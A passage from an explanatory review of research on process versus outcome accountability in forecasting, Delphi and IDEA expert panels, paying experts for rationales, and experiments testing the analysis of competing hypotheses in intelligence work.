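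Patil and colleagues also suspect that in many of the experiments, the process and outcome conditions differed in other ways. Participants held accountable for their process typically expected an interview about how they had reached their decisions, which suggests that somebody values their thinking, while those held accountable for outcomes often expected only a bonus for being right. The wording can matter too, since participants may be asked to explain their decisions ("we ask that you explain") or ordered to ("you will be required to explain"). Some of the apparent benefit of process accountability may therefore come from treating people with respect.

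### Conformity errors and deviation errors

In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) tested how accountability affects people's use of a prescribed method. Participants learned to predict uncertain results from several cues. Those held accountable for their process followed the method too closely, and those held accountable for their outcomes departed from it too often.

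Which error reduces accuracy more depends on how good the method is. Suppose a rule gives the right answer 80% of the time and no one can identify the exceptions in advance. Someone who always follows the rule is right 80% of the time, while someone who looks for exceptions, and in effect overrides the rule at random a fifth of the time, is right only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. If conditions change so that the rule is right only 40% of the time, always following it gives 40% accuracy, and overriding it a fifth of the time gives 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44%. Someone who notices the change and does the opposite of the rule is right 60% of the time.

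In two further studies, Patil and colleagues found that self-focused group norms reduced the excessive conformity that came with process accountability, and that other-focused norms reduced the excessive deviation that came with outcome accountability. *The effect of process and outcome accountability on individual exploration* instead predicts that process accountability will encourage people to explore new ideas, while outcome accountability will encourage them to exploit old ones.

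### A ten-month forecasting tournament

The best evidence about real forecasts comes from an experiment that Chang and colleagues ran within a forecasting tournament. IARPA, a research agency serving US intelligence, sponsored the tournament from August 2014 to June 2015. The 1,850 forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015, and update their forecasts whenever they liked. About a third worked alone and the others worked in teams. Most were American men, and nearly all had a degree.

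All the forecasters first took a 90-minute online course in methods that had improved accuracy in earlier years, such as finding a base rate, looking for relevant information and revising forecasts over time. The course also covered political topics, such as the goals of powerful people and the rules of important institutions. Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned the forecasters to be judged on their process, their accuracy, or both equally (hybrid accountability).

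The process score ran from 0 to 100. Half of it came from four measures of activity: how often forecasters updated their forecast on each question, how many links they put in their rationales, how often they clicked on news stories on the platform, and how many rationales they submitted as their best work. Chang and colleagues chose these measures because they had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years. The forecasters knew roughly how this half of the score worked but not which activities counted.

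The other half came from ratings by forecasters who had taken the same training and were not competing with the writers. They rated each rationale from 1 to 5 for how much it helped them with their own forecasts and how well it applied the training, without seeing the writer's name or probability. On average, about 11 people rated each rationale, and Chang and colleagues corrected for harsh and lenient raters.

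The table shows the Brier scores of each group's average forecast, on the 0 to 2 scale where lower is better. It also shows how often reading a rationale from each group led a rater to change her own forecast.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the average forecast | Viewings that led to an update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Process and outcome (hybrid) | 0.297 | 9.9% |
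| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |

The process group's average forecasts were significantly worse than either other group's. The difference was useful but not dramatic. On yes-or-no questions, someone who always gave 63% to the outcome that happened would score 0.277, and someone who always gave it 59% would score 0.330.

The difference between individual forecasters was smaller. Process-accountable forecasters scored 0.018 worse than outcome-accountable ones, a difference that was barely statistically significant and was not significant when Chang and colleagues used unsquared error. *Supplementary Examples and Analyses*, the paper's appendix, compares forecasters with the average on each question and estimates the gap at about a tenth of a standard deviation. Individual hybrid forecasters did not differ reliably from outcome-accountable ones, although the outcome group's average forecast became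 more accurate than the hybrid group's as each question went on.

The groups may have differed more than their members because averaging cancels errors only when people make different ones. For example, if an event doesn't happen, forecasts of 10% and 50% have a mean score of 0.26, but their average, 30%, scores 0.18. Two forecasts of 36% also have a mean score of 0.26, but averaging them doesn't improve on that. If judging people on their process made their forecasts more alike, it would harm the group's average forecast more than the typical member's. This would fit the conformity that Patil and colleagues found in the laboratory, but it is only a guess, because Chang and colleagues do not report how much forecasts varied within each group, and they scored individuals and groups by different methods.

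Individuals in the process and outcome groups did about equally well on questions early in the season, but the outcome group did better on later ones. Chang and colleagues had expected process accountability to help at first, because standard methods protect beginners from common mistakes, but the Brier scores show no early advantage.

### Why did the process group fall behind?

The process group's poor result is surprising because it had the strongest incentive to use methods associated with accuracy. With each forecast, forecasters could mark which of the ten concepts from the training they had applied, and they marked 1.6 on average. In all three groups, people who marked more concepts were more accurate. But among people who marked the same number, those in the process group were still less accurate. The gap was about as large as the one associated with marking two or three fewer concepts.

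A likely explanation is that the activities in the process score were signs of good forecasting more than causes of it. Someone who is curious about North Korea will read more news, add more links and update more often. Rewarding forecasters for links gets them to add more links without making them curious.

Feedback may also explain part of the result. The outcome group received new accuracy scores about three times a month, which could help forecasters notice and correct overconfidence during the season. Everyone could see how the questions had turned out, but the process group did not get a detailed breakdown of its Brier scores until the season was over. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of being judged on accuracy from the effect of regularly seeing one's score.

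The process group received slower and less complete feedback. It was given monthly activity scores and examples of good rationales, but no ratings of its own rationales during the first three months. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that more detailed and personal feedback might have improved its forecasts.

The instructions may also have been confusing. In the appendix's copy of the letter to process-accountable forecasters, the first sentence says they will be judged on "the accuracy of your forecasts (outcome)", though the rest of the letter correctly describes the process score. This may be a copying error in the appendix. If the forecasters did receive that sentence, some may have thought that accuracy counted, and the experiment would then have understated the difference between the two kinds of accountability.

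The experiment also compared different rewards, and did not test whether writing a rationale was better than not writing one. Forecasters in every group could write rationales, and many did. The process score also involved little of what people usually mean by review, since nobody with authority over the forecast checked the sources, challenged a weak step or sent the work back. A process score that depended on catching errors might have worked better.

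Finally, the tournament suited outcome accountability unusually well because it had more than a hundred questions with clear answers, many of which came within weeks. Somebody assessing whether an AI system could cause a catastrophe may make only a few such judgements a year and never learn whether the probabilities were right. The tournament therefore supports scoring whatever can be scored, such as near-term predictions about a system's test results. It is much weaker evidence against judging people on their reasoning when there are no outcomes to score.

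### What readers gained

The process group helped other people more. One question in the tournament was whether anyone would officially announce a no-fly zone over part of Syria before March 2015. One forecaster put the probability at 15%, arguing that the zone would need hundreds of American aircraft and cost about $1 billion a month, that it had no United Nations mandate, and that Russia and Syria opposed it. A rater who had put the probability at 30% found his rationale very useful and lowered her forecast to 15%. No announcement came, so her Brier score improved from 0.18 to 0.045.

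Raters changed their forecasts in this way after 10.6% of viewings of process-accountable rationales and 8.2% of viewings of outcome-accountable ones, a difference of about 24 updates per 1,000 viewings. When raters did update, their forecasts improved by about the same amount whichever group wrote the rationale. The process group's rationales were therefore more helpful because they persuaded raters to update more often, and most updates were improvements.

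Chang and colleagues report that 85% of updates, across all the groups, made the forecast more accurate. This figure may overstate the value of the reasons raters read, because returning to an old forecast can improve it anyway. For example, a rater who sees that a deadline is close and nothing has happened should lower her probability whatever she has just read. Measuring the effect of the reasons would have required some raters to revisit their forecasts without reading any, as in experiments on the Delphi method, where researchers can vary what experts see between rounds.

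The usefulness ratings raise a similar doubt. Across 105,216 ratings of 9,812 rationales, raters scored the process group's rationales 0.17 points higher on a five-point scale than the outcome group's. Adjusting for length and for the number of training concepts the writer had marked reduced the difference to 0.01 points. Raters could see a rationale's length but not which concepts the writer had marked. More accurate forecasters tended to write rationales that raters found more useful, but the correlation was only 0.27 in size.

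A group could still gain overall if its members forecast slightly worse but explained themselves better. Suppose, as a rough calculation, that every update improved a reader's score by 0.135, as in the Syrian example. The extra updates would then improve readers' scores by about 0.024 × 0.135 = 0.003 per viewing, and six readers would be enough to make up for the writer's loss of 0.018. The typical gain was probably smaller than in an example chosen as an illustration, so more readers would probably be needed. If only a supervisor read the rationale, the gain would be far smaller than the writer's loss.

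Hybrid accountability looks like the best compromise. The hybrid group's average forecast closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between the process group and the more accurate outcome group, and its rationales kept about 70% of the process group's advantage in persuading readers. Chang and colleagues tested only an equal weighting of process and outcome, so a different mix might do better.

### Is any accountability better than none?

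Chang and colleagues also compared outcome accountability with no accountability and found a much larger difference. The average forecast of the group with no accountability scored 0.411, against 0.282 for a group held accountable for its accuracy. They conclude that accountability improves forecasting.

The comparison is poor, though. Both groups had come to the tournament through press coverage, and they used a separate platform with fewer entry requirements. The group with no accountability received no training and no feedback on its forecasts, while the other group had about 15 minutes of training. It also isn't clear how people ended up in each group. Chang and colleagues write in their description of the participants that they assigned these recruits at random, but they make an exception for the group with no accountability when describing the design, and they write in the results section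 that its members "were not randomly assigned".

Lack of training probably does not explain the difference. In the main experiment, outcome-accountable forecasters scored about the same without the training (0.269) as with it (0.277). But the lack of feedback could explain much of the difference, and so could differences between the people if they were not assigned at random.

Chang and colleagues estimate that outcome accountability improved accuracy about twice as much as process accountability did, compared with no accountability. They calculated this by combining the gap between outcome and process accountability in the main experiment with the gap between outcome and no accountability among the separately recruited forecasters. They never compared process-accountable forecasters with a matched group that had no accountability, so the tournament doesn't show whether judging people on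 their reasoning makes their forecasts more accurate than not judging them at all.

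## Do forecasters become more accurate by reading each other's reasons?

A forecaster who improves her forecast after reading a colleague's rationale may have learned something from it, or she may only have needed to look at the question again. Chang and colleagues could not tell which of these explained the updates prompted by process-accountable rationales. Some experiments with expert panels do separate the two explanations, but their results are mixed, and the theoretical case for reading reasons is much clearer than the experimental evidence.

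### When two people both say 75%

Suppose two people each give an event a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1. Each then finds evidence that triples the odds to 3 to 1, so both say 75%. If their evidence is independent, combining it triples the odds twice, to 9 to 1, or 90%. But if their evidence is the same newspaper article, it should count only once, and the combined forecast is still 75%.

The two forecasts are the same whether the forecasters have independent evidence or both rely on one article, so no formula that uses only the forecasts can be right in both cases. Averaging gives 75%, which is too cautious if the evidence is independent. Multiplying the odds gives 90%, which is too confident if both rely on the article. Either mistake worsens the expected Brier score by 0.15² = 0.0225 on the 0 to 1 scale. Someone who reads the forecasters' reasons can see whether both rely on the article.

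Forecasters' evidence often overlaps only partly, and then the right answer can be lower than both forecasts. Suppose two people, starting from even odds, have both read a report that multiplies the odds by six, and each also knows a separate fact that halves them. Both arrive at 3 to 1 and say 75%. Together, they know one thing that multiplies the odds by six and two things that halve them, which makes the odds 1.5 to 1, or 60%, but they couldn't work this out from the two forecasts alone.

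*Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a general model. The model assumes that everyone knows how much the experts' evidence overlaps on average, which is more than most forecasters know about their colleagues. Reasons still help, because they show which pieces of evidence overlap. The table applies the paper's formulas to experts who share half their evidence with one another. It shows how much evidence a perfect reasoner could extract from the experts' reports, where 1 is the amount that a single expert has. Evidence is measured by how far it moves the logarithm of the odds towards the truth, on average.

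| Experts who have reported | Numbers only | With reasons, if later experts have less and less to add | With reasons, if each later expert adds the same amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.94 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 5.50 |

If experts report only numbers, the total can never exceed 2, however many experts there are, because averaging doesn't remove an error they all picked up from the same source. Reasons let a reader count the shared evidence once and add whatever is new. This makes a great difference if every expert knows something new. If later experts have less and less to add, numbers alone eventually provide as much, but more slowly. In the model, reasons add nothing if the experts share all their evidence or none of it, since a reader who knows this can combine the numbers perfectly.

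### How a Delphi panel works

The best-studied way of exchanging forecasts is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation designed in the 1950s. Suppose a facilitator asks nine experts for the probability that a bill will become law this year. They answer privately, and the facilitator tells them that the median is 30% and that the middle half of the answers runs from 20% to 40%. In the classical version, anyone outside that range may have to give reasons. An expert who said 10% might explain that the committee chair has ruled out a hearing before November. The facilitator circulates the reasons without names, and everyone forecasts again. This continues until the answers change little between rounds, and the panel's forecast is the mean or median of the last round.

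Anonymity should let panellists judge an argument without knowing how senior its author is, and change their minds without losing face. In *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend asking all panellists for reasons, not just those with extreme answers, because panellists who make similar forecasts may have different grounds for them. The two people who both say 75% have different reasons, but the classical version would never have asked either of them to explain.

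Rowe and Wright count 12 studies in which Delphi panels did better than a simple average of judgements from people who had not interacted, two in which they did worse and two in which there was no substantial difference. Delphi did better than ordinary meetings in five studies, worse in one and about the same in two. But only five of the 12 favourable studies found that accuracy improved significantly between rounds, and two of those five may have used the same data. The other seven found gains that were not significant, or that appeared only for some questions or some panels. An earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperformed other structured methods.

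This record provides little evidence about whether reading other people's reasons improves accuracy. Laboratory studies generally gave panellists only the mean or median of the group's answers, so most of the 12 wins were probably not due to anyone's reasons. Many panellists were also students answering questions on subjects they knew little about, such as the diameter of Jupiter. People who know little about a subject may sensibly move towards the average, even when it is only an average of other people's guesses.

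### Separating reasons from second thoughts

A panel's last forecast can be more accurate than its first because members reconsidered, saw the group's numbers, or read each other's reasons. Both forecasts are averages, so averaging doesn't explain the improvement. To measure the effect of reasons, researchers need to compare a group that reads them with one that simply answers again and another that sees only the numbers.

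Two early experiments included groups that answered again without feedback, and Rowe and Wright report that feedback was either superfluous or harmful in both. One of the experiments, by Boje and Murnighan in 1982, gave panellists some written arguments. Rowe and Wright think that no kind of feedback would have helped with its task and participants. That may be true, but it is an easy explanation to give for an unwelcome result.

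In a RAND study, *The Delphi Method, IV*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) asked two groups 20 general-knowledge questions and let them revise their answers after receiving feedback. Telling people their own percentile in the group did not improve accuracy any more than giving them the median and quartiles. When the researchers added a relevant fact to the median and quartiles, people changed more answers and their accuracy improved significantly. However, the researchers chose that fact for them, whereas panellists reading one another's rationales have to separate the useful facts from irrelevant ones and mistakes.

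The most direct test is an experiment in Rowe and Wright's *The impact of task characteristics* (1996). Some panellists simply answered again, some saw the group's means and medians, and others read the group's reasons but not its averages. Accuracy improved most among those who read reasons. They were the least inclined to change their forecasts, but when they did, they tended to move towards the right answer. The other two groups made bigger changes that did not tend to improve their accuracy. Rowe and Wright's explanation is that people feel pressure to conform when they see an average but can assess a reason.

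That is good evidence for exchanging reasons, although it comes from a single experiment. Since the people who read reasons saw no averages, the experiment doesn't show what happens when panellists get both, as they usually do in practice. Rowe and Wright also cite a 1974 study by Best, which provides some evidence that people judge more accurately when they see averages with reasons than when they see averages alone.

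Two other studies in their review fit the pooling example. In one, by Sniezek, all the panellists had the same information, and Delphi was no more accurate than a plain average. In the other, computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over successive rounds on questions about their own fields, and less accurate on other questions. Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, likewise conclude that a change of mind after group deliberation is more likely to be appropriate when the group's members are varied.

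### Agreement is not accuracy

Delphi panelists' answers nearly always move closer together, but this alone doesn't show that they have become more accurate. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that answers usually converged markedly from one round to the next. *Delphi Critique*, a hostile review of the method, dismissed the result as "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus".

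Convergence by itself cannot improve the panel's average forecast. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 20%, 40% and 90%, an average of 50%, and it then happens. If they all move to 50%, the average and the panel's Brier score of 0.25 stay the same. For the panel to improve, the people further from the truth have to move more than those closer to it. If the person at 90% has good evidence and stays put while the other two move to 60%, the average rises to 70% and the score improves to 0.09. The panel can also get worse if the person who stays put is stubborn and wrong.

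Reading each other's reasons may increase disagreement among experts. In *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*, Meijering and Tobi (2016) gave some experts only the panel's rationales and others the rationales with summary statistics. The two groups changed their opinions by about the same amount, but in one of the questionnaire's two sections, agreement fell among the experts who saw only rationales. Meijering and Tobi did not measure accuracy, so these experts may have been right to disagree more, even though an organisation that judged its panel by consensus would have concluded that the panel was not working.

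### Readers who keep their own answers

Good reasons can improve a panel's forecasts only if someone changes their forecast after reading them. In *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts* (2011), Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues studied people forecasting Australian rules football. Their results supported the idea that less confident forecasters are more likely to change their forecasts. This helps a panel only if the less confident forecasters are also less accurate.

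People generally give advice less weight than their own opinions, a tendency that psychologists call egocentric discounting. They still benefit from other people's forecasts, but less than they could. If two equally good forecasters make unrelated errors, averaging their forecasts halves the expected squared error. A forecaster who gives the other's forecast only a fifth of the weight still reduces the expected squared error by 32%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

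People may discount advice because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. If so, written reasons should help. Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, recommend asking panellists for detailed reasoning and using it as the feedback, because they consider it the best clue to the truth. They also think panellists would discount advice less if they were more involved and motivated.

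In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (2023), Bolger, Rowe and colleagues asked 252 participants ten yes-or-no questions about the near future. Participants wrote a rationale for each answer and gave their confidence in it. They then read between 6 and 18 answers with rationales, collected earlier from 30 other people, and could change their own. Whatever a participant had answered, two thirds of the answers they read disagreed with theirs. Even so, participants changed at most just over one answer in ten. They changed answers for the worse about as often as for the better, so accuracy did not improve overall.

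Information overload does not seem to have been the problem. In *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, which appears to describe the same experiment, Belton, Wright and colleagues found no evidence of it in groups of up to 19. Participants rated the effort at about 53 out of 100, roughly what people report for ordinary computer tasks. The rationales may have been too thin. For example, a typical argument that China and the United States would resume trade talks was that they had to, because stock markets were falling and both countries would benefit. Such an argument contains little that a reader hadn't already thought of. However, Bolger and colleagues considered many of the rationales quite persuasive.

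Another explanation is that people interpret new information in favour of the answer they already prefer. Bolger and colleagues think this may have happened when participants assessed the rationales. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their answers more often. Unlike in the football study, people who had been less confident at first did not change their answers more often than others.

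The experiment also made it hard for participants to improve, because most of the answers they read disagreed with their own. Anyone who was right at first therefore saw a majority for the wrong answer. Suppose that of 300 first answers, 200 were right and 100 were wrong, roughly in line with the reported results. If people had changed a tenth of their answers at random, 20 right answers would have become wrong and only 10 wrong ones would have become right. For the changes to balance, as they roughly did, wrong answers must have been about twice as likely to change as right ones. So participants may have been slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or the rationales slightly more helpful, than "no net gain" suggests.

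The experiment cannot show whether the rationales caused the improvement, because every participant read them. Isolating their effect would have required one group that saw only the other participants' answers and another that answered again without seeing either. The measure of accuracy also missed smaller improvements. A participant whose confidence in a wrong answer fell from 80% to 60% was counted as unchanged, though her Brier score would have improved from 0.64 to 0.36.

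More persuasive rationales wouldn't necessarily have helped either. Bolger and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were much more likely to accept advice that came with reasons, and written reasons had a greater effect than spoken ones. But accepting advice improves accuracy only if the advice is good. On one of the ten questions, substantially more changes reduced accuracy than improved it.

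### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol, developed largely by researchers at the University of Melbourne, adds discussion to the standard Delphi panel, in which members can't ask each other what they meant. IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each member of a small group first investigates the question alone and makes a private estimate, usually with a lowest and a highest plausible value. The group then sees everyone's estimates and discusses the reasons behind them with the help of a facilitator. Members don't have to agree, and each makes a second private estimate afterward. The facilitator then combines these second estimates, usually by averaging them.

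The discussion can clear up differences in how forecasters interpret a question. If one takes "becomes law this year" to mean that the president signs the bill, and another that it takes effect, they are forecasting different events. Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, with 76 participants in eight groups. The participants' judgements improved after the discussion, partly because it removed such ambiguities. As in the Delphi studies, though, comparing first and second estimates doesn't separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of thinking about the question again.

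It is unclear whether discussion is better than exchanging written reasons. Rowe and Wright compared Delphi with the nominal group technique, in which panellists also talk between private estimates. Some studies found the nominal group technique better, one found Delphi better, and others found no notable difference. Rowe and Wright suspect that talking gives the most vocal or eloquent panellists too much influence.

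The repliCATS project used the IDEA protocol to predict whether published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would replicate, meaning that a repeat study would find a statistically significant result in the same direction. In one test, five groups of five people assessed 25 findings that other researchers had already tried to replicate. They classified 21 of the 25 (84%) correctly. With so few findings, the groups' long-run success rate could plausibly be between about 65% and 94%.

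This is an impressive result for a difficult task, and a rare case in which reasoned judgements about research can be checked against what happened. It shows that people who exchange reasons can predict well. But all the groups used the protocol, so the test doesn't show whether exchanging reasons leads to better predictions than exchanging only numbers.

### Paying for explanations

Writing a good rationale takes time, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Srinivasan and colleagues propose a way to pay experts for doing it. Experts report one at a time to a supervisor, who states her own probability after each report. Each expert can see all the earlier reports. Once the outcome is known, each expert is paid according to how much their report improved the supervisor's log score, the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened.

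Suppose each one-point improvement in the log score is worth $1,000 to the two experts who each found evidence that triples the odds. The first expert has already moved the supervisor to 75%. The second explains that her evidence is independent, and the supervisor moves to 90%. If the event happens, the score improves by ln 0.90 − ln 0.75 = 0.182, and the second expert earns $182. If it does not, the score changes by ln 0.10 − ln 0.25 = −0.916, and she owes $916. The event has a 90% chance, so she can expect to earn 0.9 × $182 − 0.1 × $916, or about $72.

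If she has read only the same article as the first expert and admits it, the supervisor stays at 75% and she earns nothing. If she instead pretends her evidence is new and writes a rationale that persuades the supervisor to say 90%, the event still has only a 75% chance, so she can expect to lose about $92.

However, the second expert can earn the same $72 without writing any reasons, because a supervisor who trusts her will move to 90% even if she sends only that number. The next expert then can't tell what evidence the number is based on. Srinivasan and colleagues propose that the supervisor commit in advance to ignoring any report that comes without reasons. If writing the rationale takes effort the expert values at $50, she will now write it, because she can expect to be $22 better off.

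The supervisor may find this promise hard to keep because she is also paid for accuracy. If a trusted expert sends her a forecast of 90% without reasons, she loses money by sticking to 75%. The basic scheme also doesn't reward experts for giving their real reasons rather than any others that would lead the supervisor to 90%. To fix this, Srinivasan and colleagues suggest also paying experts for the supervisor's later accuracy, since later experts can work out what is new in their own evidence only if they know the earlier experts' real reasons.

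A bigger practical problem is that the scheme assumes the supervisor responds fully to good evidence. Suppose the supervisor discounts advice, as people usually do, and moves only from 75% to 80%. The second expert's expected payment then falls from $72 to about $36, which no longer covers her $50 of effort, so she stops writing. The organisation could pay more per point, but it would need to know how much its supervisors discount advice. Srinivasan and colleagues prove their results mathematically for ideal reasoners and do not test the scheme on real ones.

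Srinivasan and colleagues also describe a version for questions whose outcome nobody will observe, and suggest it could help people supervise AI systems. The process stops at random after one of the reports, and each expert's payment depends on how far she moved the supervisor towards the supervisor's final belief. They expect later experts to correct misleading rationales. But if all the experts rely on the same mistaken source, nobody will correct it, and they will be paid for leading the supervisor to the wrong answer.

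## Do prescribed formats for analysis produce better judgements?

Most of the forecasters described so far could set out their reasons however they liked. Intelligence agencies instead train analysts in structured analytic techniques, which are prescribed written procedures for weighing evidence, and mark reports against a common list of standards. A prescribed format might stop analysts from leaving out base rates and contrary evidence, but a flawed one could lead every analyst in an agency to make the same mistake.

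### Standards after Iraq

US intelligence agencies tightened their rules after failing to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001 and wrongly judging, before the 2003 war, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A popular explanation for the Iraq error is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) recounts that a 2004 US law required agencies to use structured techniques, and that Britain made similar reforms. It objects that agencies adopted most of the techniques because they looked sensible, with little effort to test them.

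The American standards are in Intelligence Community Directive 203. Tetlock and Mellers reproduced the 2007 version, a list that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) later replaced with a fuller text, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysis must be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources, and it must meet nine "tradecraft" standards, which keep most of the 2007 list. Most of the nine concern things a reader can check on the page. Where appropriate, analysts should name indicators, meaning future observations that would change their judgement. Under the accuracy standard, analysts should not avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong.

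The directive also defines words for probability. "Very unlikely" means 5% to 20%, "unlikely" 20% to 45% and "likely" 55% to 80%. This makes reports clearer and easier to score later, but the ranges are wide. If an analyst puts an event at 57% and writes "likely", a reader who assumes the middle of the range will take it as 67.5%. That worsens the reader's expected Brier score by 0.105², or about 0.011 on the 0 to 1 scale.

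The directive requires every agency to evaluate its reports regularly against the standards, but it doesn't require anyone to score the forecasts afterwards. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts. An agency can therefore know that its reports follow the standards better every year without knowing whether its forecasts have improved.

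### The analysis of competing hypotheses

The directive requires analysts to consider alternatives but doesn't specify how. One of the best-known methods is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed within US intelligence. Heuer presented it as a way to improve both accuracy and accountability. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls it "a surprisingly effective, proven process" and recommends it for controversial issues, where analysts want to leave an "audit trail" of how they reached their judgement.

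Suppose an analyst has to judge whether a new chemical plant makes fertiliser or weapons. She lists the hypotheses across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side. She rates how well each item fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).

| Evidence | Fertiliser | Weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Armed guards surround the site | −1 | 1 |
| An informant says the army runs it | −1 | 2 |
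| The owner openly ordered standard fertiliser equipment | 2 | −2 |
| Local farmers have contracts to buy the output | 2 | −1 |
| Total of the negative ratings | −2 | −3 |

The analyst adds up only the negative ratings and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, which here is fertiliser. She should also remove evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, check whether her conclusion depends on a few critical items, and list indicators to watch for.

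Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) requires the analyst to look for evidence against every hypothesis, including the one she favours. The Oregon experiments give this idea some support, because listing contrary reasons as well as supporting ones improved calibration. ACH's problems arise when the analyst combines the evidence she has gathered.

Suppose two allied agencies also report that the army runs the plant, and both got this from the same informant. If the analyst enters their reports as new evidence, the total for fertiliser falls to −4, and she switches to weapons because the informant's claim is counted three times. A careful analyst could notice that the three rows depend on each other, but nothing in the matrix shows it.

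The matrix also leaves out the base rate. Suppose only 2 in 100 plants of this kind make weapons, or odds of 1 to 49. Suppose too that the guards are twice as likely at a weapons plant as at a fertiliser plant, the informant's claim three times as likely, the equipment order a quarter as likely and the contracts half as likely. If the four items are otherwise independent, they multiply the odds by 2 × 3 × ¼ × ½ = 0.75, and the probability of weapons is about 1.5%. Counting the informant three times would raise it to 12%. That is a serious error, but the analyst would still think fertiliser much more likely, whereas the matrix would have led her to favour weapons.

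Mandel and colleagues object most to ACH's rule of ignoring supporting evidence. In their example, one hypothesis has four ratings of 2 and one of −2, and its rival has three ratings of 0, one of 1 and one of −1. ACH ranks the rival higher because it has less evidence against it, even though it has almost none in its favour. They suspect that the rule comes from misapplying the philosopher Karl Popper's point about universal claims. One black swan disproves "all swans are white", but one piece of conflicting evidence rarely disproves a claim about a single chemical plant.

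### Testing the technique on analysts

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. A random half took their scheduled half-day of ACH training and then used the technique on a problem. The other half did the problem before their training. In the problem, a captured man belonged to one of four fictitious tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the local population. The analysts knew 12 facts about him, such as his languages and whether he had a job, and how common each was in every tribe. Bayes' theorem (the rule for updating odds used in the plant example) gives probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31% that he belonged to each tribe, if the facts are independent within each tribe.

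The control group also had to write, with instructions to consider how likely each hypothesis was, say which information was most useful and explain why the alternatives were wrong. The experiment therefore compares a prescribed format with a free-form rationale, which is the right comparison for this question, but it can't show whether either is better than writing nothing.

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) later examined what the same 50 analysts had written. The two papers report one experiment, though they can be mistaken for independent tests. The table combines their results.

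| Result | ACH group | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error in the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Average sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Chose the right tribe as most likely | 36% | 33% |
| Used the base rates | 12% | 52% |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the facts | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Final conclusion matched their own working, where this could be judged | 64% | 100% |

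The error is the average gap between an analyst's probabilities and the calculated ones. The difference in error between the groups was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with ACH increasing the average error by as much as 0.11 or reducing it by about 0.02, so any benefit on this problem is probably too small to be useful.

Both groups did badly. An analyst who ignored all 12 facts and used the tribes' shares of the population as her probabilities would have had an average error of 0.095, less than half that of either group, though she would have named the wrong tribe as most likely. Analysts were given these base rates, but ACH's instructions gave them no reason to use them.

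Analysts who used ACH did become much better at recognising which facts were useful, as one would expect from a procedure that makes people compare every fact with every hypothesis. In the control group, analysts with this skill made better judgements, but in the ACH group it had almost no relationship with accuracy. The analysts using ACH seem to have learned something from filling in the matrix but not applied it when they turned the ratings into a conclusion.

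Few of the trained analysts followed the technique exactly: only 5 of the 25 relied solely on contrary evidence, and 19 added up the evidence on both sides. This may have been sensible, since the official rule discards information, but the experiment therefore tested ACH as analysts use it after half a day's training. A format could also improve accuracy by making people more consistent, as in the lens model, but ACH does not seem to have done so here. Only one of the 25 rated the evidence consistently, compared with four of the nine untrained analysts for whom Dhami and colleagues could judge this. Across both groups, four of the five consistent analysts chose the right tribe, compared with only 9 of the 29 inconsistent ones. Five people are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that a format that did make analysts consistent might be worth having.

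The problem was also much tidier than real intelligence work. Dhami and colleagues see no reason why ACH should help with messy problems if it doesn't help with a simple one. One possible reason is that real analysts have to think of the hypotheses themselves. This experiment gave participants the four tribes, and nearly everyone in both groups listed all of them, so it could hardly test whether ACH helps people notice possibilities they would otherwise overlook.

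Other tests are mostly small, and their results are mixed. In a study of 24 people that Dhami and colleagues review, ACH reduced confirmation bias among people without experience as analysts but not among people with it, partly because the experienced people were less biased to begin with. Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches in 2000 and found that it offered a significant advantage, according to the Federation of American Scientists in *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006).

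Another experiment tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office teaches to British intelligence staff. It used a scenario adapted from the pre-war intelligence on Iraqi weapons, the case that had made the reforms seem necessary. ACH had no significant effect on confirmation bias, or on how far people's conclusions depended on the order in which they read the evidence. The experiment had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so ACH may have helped a little. The possibility that a source was lying had the most influence on people's judgements of credibility, but the scoring in this version of ACH took no account of credibility.

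### Correcting the numbers afterwards

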